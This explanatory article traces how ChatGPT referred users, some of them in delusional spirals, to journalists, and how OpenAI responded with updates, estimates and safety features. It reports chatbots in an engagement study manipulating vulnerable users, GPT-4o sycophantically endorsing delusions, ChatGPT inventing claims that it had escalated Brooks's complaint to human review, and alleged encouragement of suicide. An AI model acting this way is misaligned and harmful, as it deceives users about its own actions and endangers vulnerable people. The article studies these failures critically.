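This distinction is real, and a company that followed it would not want anyone to use ChatGPT as much as Brooks did. But it doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, because an additional monthly user is someone who comes back. Brooks started paying $20 a month in the first week of his delusion, when he reached the limits of the free version.

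Research partly supports Yudkowsky's worry. Micah Carroll, who later took a job at OpenAI, worked on a study in which chatbots optimized for engagement talked to fictional users. The chatbots behaved normally with most users but became manipulative with the most vulnerable. One told a former drug addict that a small amount of heroin would be fine if it helped with his work. In the real chat logs, conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot implied it was sentient. This is only a correlation, and people who were already absorbed may have prompted more of these messages.

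None of this shows what OpenAI trained ChatGPT to do. Ratings from people who like praise could produce the same sycophancy without anyone aiming for longer conversations. The referrals don't help much in deciding between these two explanations. A reporter might talk the user out of the belief and so reduce engagement. But Brooks's outreach also gave him and ChatGPT more to do, such as drafting messages and interpreting the lack of replies.

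### Is it just ordinary publicity advice?

A plainer explanation is that ChatGPT may simply repeat the common advice that someone with a story should write to a reporter who covers the subject. This wouldn't require flattery, a long conversation or memory.

Several observations fit this explanation. Hill also heard from people with everyday consumer complaints, who had no delusion for ChatGPT to build on. Chatbots recommended LessWrong to a user who asked where to post, even on accounts with no history. In the test by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-4o suggested contacting a paranormal investigator when a user wrote in their first message that their reflection was a malevolent entity. This seems to be the closest any published test has come to reproducing a referral.

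This explanation is probably enough for the consumer complaints, but it leaves out the most important part of the delusional cases, which is why ChatGPT treated the users' claims as worth reporting. A sensible adviser who heard that a recruiter had broken modern encryption would want to check that before suggesting whom to call. GPT-4o made both mistakes in its reply about the reflection, accepting a false premise and then giving the conventional advice for someone in that situation. If this is right, a model that stopped endorsing delusions would send fewer deluded people to reporters, but it could easily keep sending them people with minor consumer complaints, such as a $20 overcharge.

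## What did OpenAI do, and does ChatGPT still send people to journalists?

OpenAI's executives were among the first to get strange emails. In March 2025, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders began hearing from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human had and believed it was revealing secrets of the universe to them. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), a Times article by Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, calls these emails one of the first signs of the problem. Altman forwarded them to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that this "got it on our radar" as a behavior the company hadn't seen before.

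Hill also began receiving more emails that month. ChatGPT may not have told people to email the executives, since anyone who thinks ChatGPT is extraordinary might write to the head of the company that makes it. But OpenAI, much like Hill, learned about these conversations through emails, and at about the same time.

OpenAI couldn't easily tell how common these cases were. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

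OpenAI did have one relevant study, in which its safety researchers and a team at MIT had analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes, and heavy users' conversations sometimes turned to AI consciousness. The researchers considered nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but they weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea lapsed for months, and in the meantime Brooks talked to ChatGPT for an average of about 14 hours a day.

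### The April update

On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. Its longer May 2 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what went wrong in more detail.

The update trained the model partly on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

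OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. The new version did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' reactions. It later called that decision "the wrong call" and promised to add such a test and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release.

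OpenAI's account is unusually candid for a technology company, but it explains only a small part of what Hill reported. The April update was fully live for about three days before the rollback began. The strange emails had started before the update, and Torres's and Brooks's delusions began in May, after the rollback. OpenAI had restored the version of GPT-4o from just before the update, so any sycophancy in that version came back with it. OpenAI wrote in the post that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while."

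OpenAI also wrote that users' saved memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. This gives some support to Toner's concern about cross-chat memory, and OpenAI has access to the data.

### From stock replies to a new model

OpenAI replied to Rolling Stone about the death of Alexander Taylor around the time of Hill's June article. The company said it was trying to reduce the ways ChatGPT might "unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior," as quoted by Nolan (2025) in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. The word "existing" implies that the trouble starts with the user, which is close to Gruber's view. Futurism writer Frank Landymore noted that OpenAI gave the same copy-pasted reply to reports of AI psychosis for more than a month.

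OpenAI went further on August 4. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but called these cases rare. It also introduced the break reminders that OpenAI's researchers had thought of months earlier. A pop-up asks whether this is a good time for a break, and one of its two buttons is "Keep chatting." This seems unlikely to stop someone who believes that national security depends on the conversation.

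The larger change that month was GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model. The MIT lab from the earlier study found that the new model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises but still handled feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly. Some users attached to GPT-4o protested, and OpenAI soon brought it back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Torres and Brooks had both been paying subscribers, so people in their position could have kept using the older model.

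In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This could have reached some of the people who had kept GPT-4o, if the system recognized their conversations as sensitive.

### OpenAI's estimate of affected users

OpenAI's most detailed post, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025), estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The Decoder calculated that 0.07% of roughly 800 million weekly users would be about 560,000 people.

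To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had clinicians review them, and used them to detect signs of distress in real ChatGPT traffic. The company warns that the numbers may change a lot as its methods improve, because small errors matter when such conversations are so rare. In a group of 10,000 users, 0.07% is seven people. If the detector wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, about five of those seven would be false alarms. The detector could also miss people who were in distress.

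The estimate also doesn't measure what Hill reported. It includes people who were already ill and happened to use ChatGPT, and it may leave out people who seemed stable but believed a false theory. In its guide, OpenAI treats an "isolated delusion" as a less severe signal, and the company says it began with psychosis and mania. The estimate might not include the breastfeeding mother who talked with ChatGPT for six hours. We therefore can't use it to work out how many people ChatGPT has misled, or how many it has told to contact someone.

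OpenAI also reported that its models had improved:

- Clinicians compared answers to difficult mental health conversations and found 39% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.
- In an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the updated GPT-5 gave the desired kind of answer 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5.

The company chose test conversations that were likely to make a model fail, so neither result measures the failure rate in ordinary use. Still, 27% is a poor score for the model that was supposed to be the safer replacement in August. Clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of answers, so any score of this kind is uncertain. Georgetown Law (2025) criticized OpenAI for not explaining in detail how it identified problematic exchanges and for not committing to regular updates. The criticisms are fair, though independent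 tests also found that later OpenAI models endorse delusions less often than GPT-4o.

### Changes in 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but kept it available to outside developers. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that newer models had the warmth and conversational style that GPT-4o's fans wanted, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. OpenAI did not mention delusions as a reason. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so 0.1% could still have been several hundred thousand people.

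Two safety features followed in May. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option for adults to name a friend or relative whom the company may alert if they seem to be at serious risk of harming themselves. Trained staff review each case before an alert goes out. ChatGPT did nearly the opposite with Brooks, sending him to strangers while helping him argue with his brother. But the feature covers only self-harm, and Brooks's conversations worried his family for other reasons.

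The second feature gives ChatGPT short notes on safety concerns from a user's earlier conversations. These notes could carry a warning from one chat into the next, just as memory can carry a delusion. But OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A user who believes he has broken the world's encryption but threatens nobody might not prompt such a note.

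OpenAI does not appear to have commented publicly on the referrals. The closest it comes is a sample reply, in the October 2025 post, to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT tells the user that this is impossible and suggests talking to a mental health professional, a doctor, or a trusted friend or relative. OpenAI also changed its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to say more explicitly that they should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress. If ChatGPT follows this rule, it should send fewer deluded people to reporters, though not fewer people with minor complaints.

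### What Brooks told OpenAI

Brooks reported the referrals to OpenAI in 2025. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read Brooks's full transcript and his correspondence with the company. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Adler shows that Brooks first tried to make the report through ChatGPT.

When Brooks wrote that OpenAI needed to know about this immediately, ChatGPT answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now." Brooks was skeptical and asked whether that was true. ChatGPT said it had manually triggered a critical flag, in addition to one triggered automatically by his distress. A few hours later he asked for the status of the report, and ChatGPT said the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident."

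ChatGPT had made all of this up. It can't request a human review or detect whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew this, but he told Nolan that ChatGPT's claims were so emphatic that he wondered whether it had gained the ability. He asked the company, which confirmed that it had not.

By the time of this exchange, Brooks had realized that the mathematics was false. He no longer trusted ChatGPT about his discovery but still had to ask it whether his complaint had gone through. As in its confession to Torres, ChatGPT invented a story that seemed to provide the accountability the user demanded. The invented report could have done harm if Brooks had believed it and not contacted OpenAI himself. Adler also mentions a user, apparently Alexander Taylor, who believed he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT and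 who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025.

Brooks then told OpenAI's support team that ChatGPT had convinced him that the fate of the world was in his hands and had urged him to contact the NSA and other government agencies. After an automated exchange, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and manage what it remembered about him. Brooks answered that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for someone in the safety or legal team. The next reply said in general terms that chatbots make mistakes and encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. He tried again with files of excerpts, but OpenAI still did not engage with the details.

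Adler sympathizes with support staff who get an enormous number of messages and have little training for a crisis. That may explain the first reply, but it's a weaker excuse for the later ones, because Brooks had told them plainly that they had misunderstood him. Brooks got no answer from the people ChatGPT had sent him to, and no real answer from OpenAI, which could have fixed the problem.

Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety classifiers, programs that label messages by type, repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. He told Nolan that the company had tools that could detect that ChatGPT was "over-validating this person," but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop." Although the classifiers did not check for referrals, a system that detected the constant validation could have interrupted the conversation before ChatGPT drafted the messages to security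 agencies. Adler recommends using these tools properly, staffing support teams better, and nudging users in very long chats to start new ones.

OpenAI responded that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. What it said about the model was true, but it didn't address how its support team had acted. Adler studied only one case, so his findings don't show how OpenAI usually handles such reports.

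### The lawsuits

A California court has grouped a number of mental health cases against OpenAI into a single proceeding. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in late February, OpenAI wrote that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. The company asked people to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

Michael Lines, a California man with bipolar disorder, filed a more recent suit. *ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That He Was Jesus* (Prada, 2026) summarizes his claims. Lines alleges that during a manic episode ChatGPT told him he was Jesus Christ, and later claimed to be Jesus or God itself. He also alleges that it encouraged him to attempt suicide, and that when he wrote that he had taken a mix of medications, it only offered to "support" him. A wellness check saved his life.

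These are allegations, not court findings. Prada's summary doesn't mention ChatGPT telling Lines to contact anyone. Brooks's complaint does describe referrals, so OpenAI is more likely to have to explain them in his case, if it proceeds far enough.

### 404 Media's inbox

In October 2026 the technology news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT was referring people with ordinary technical problems to its reporters. Koebler (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems* that the site had received dozens of clearly AI-generated tips over the previous few months. About two weeks before the article, staff began asking senders how they had found the site, and everyone who answered said an AI chatbot had recommended it. In many cases the chatbot had also written the email, which staff confirmed in a handful of ChatGPT conversations that senders shared.

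One sender was a man in Russia who had lost his Instagram account and the 13 years of photos, videos and memories in it. He asked ChatGPT how to get the account back, and then whether he could email Meta, which owns Instagram. ChatGPT said he probably couldn't. It later suggested contacting Russian and international journalists, gave him a list of outlets that included Koebler's email address, and wrote the message for him in English.

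According to Koebler, the man was looking for a way to reach Meta, and ChatGPT brought up reporters. That suggestion was less prompted than those in the pattern Hill described, in which users asked what to do with a discovery and whom to tell. Other senders seem to have been looking for the press already. An Italian painter who had lost several Meta accounts told Koebler that he was searching for journalists who investigate technology companies when ChatGPT suggested him.

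Some complaints were very minor. One person asked four of the site's reporters and seven other news organizations for an "independent investigation" into why their iPhone had no Verizon service. Another complained that a ChatGPT assistant he called "Captain NORBERTA" was sometimes unreliable and that he had to double-check its work. The assistant wrote his email, which came with a press release and two other documents.

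Koebler blames the technology companies for much of this, since their users can rarely reach a person. The advice to the Russian man is therefore more reasonable than it first looks, because he had a real loss, had already appealed, and a reporter might at least get an answer from Meta. Koebler adds that some of the AI-written tips are, or could be, of real public concern, and that the site welcomes them. But ChatGPT can write up a phone with no signal in the same serious style as a real scandal, so reporters have to read further to tell them apart.

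Four days later, Koebler reported in *Behind the Blog* (2026), a staff column he writes with Samantha Cole and Joseph Cox, that many more such emails had arrived since the article. Many of the chats he had seen named several journalists, and some also suggested lawyers or academic researchers. He suspects that people in all these jobs are getting similar messages.

The report shows that the referrals were still happening eight months after GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT. It also supports the simpler explanation that ChatGPT gives people standard publicity advice, since most of these senders had real problems and did not seem delusional.

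404 Media's report doesn't show whether ChatGPT still sends delusional people to journalists. The site asked senders how they had found it, not what they believed, and someone in a delusional spiral might have written to a different reporter. The report also doesn't show that referrals have become more common per user. Hill was already getting consumer complaints in 2025, and ChatGPT has gained hundreds of millions of users since then, so the emails could have increased even if its advice had stayed the same. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (2026) points out that 404 Media had no sample that could show how often ChatGPT does this. EconoTimes quotes no response from OpenAI to the report, only the company's general advice to check important answers.
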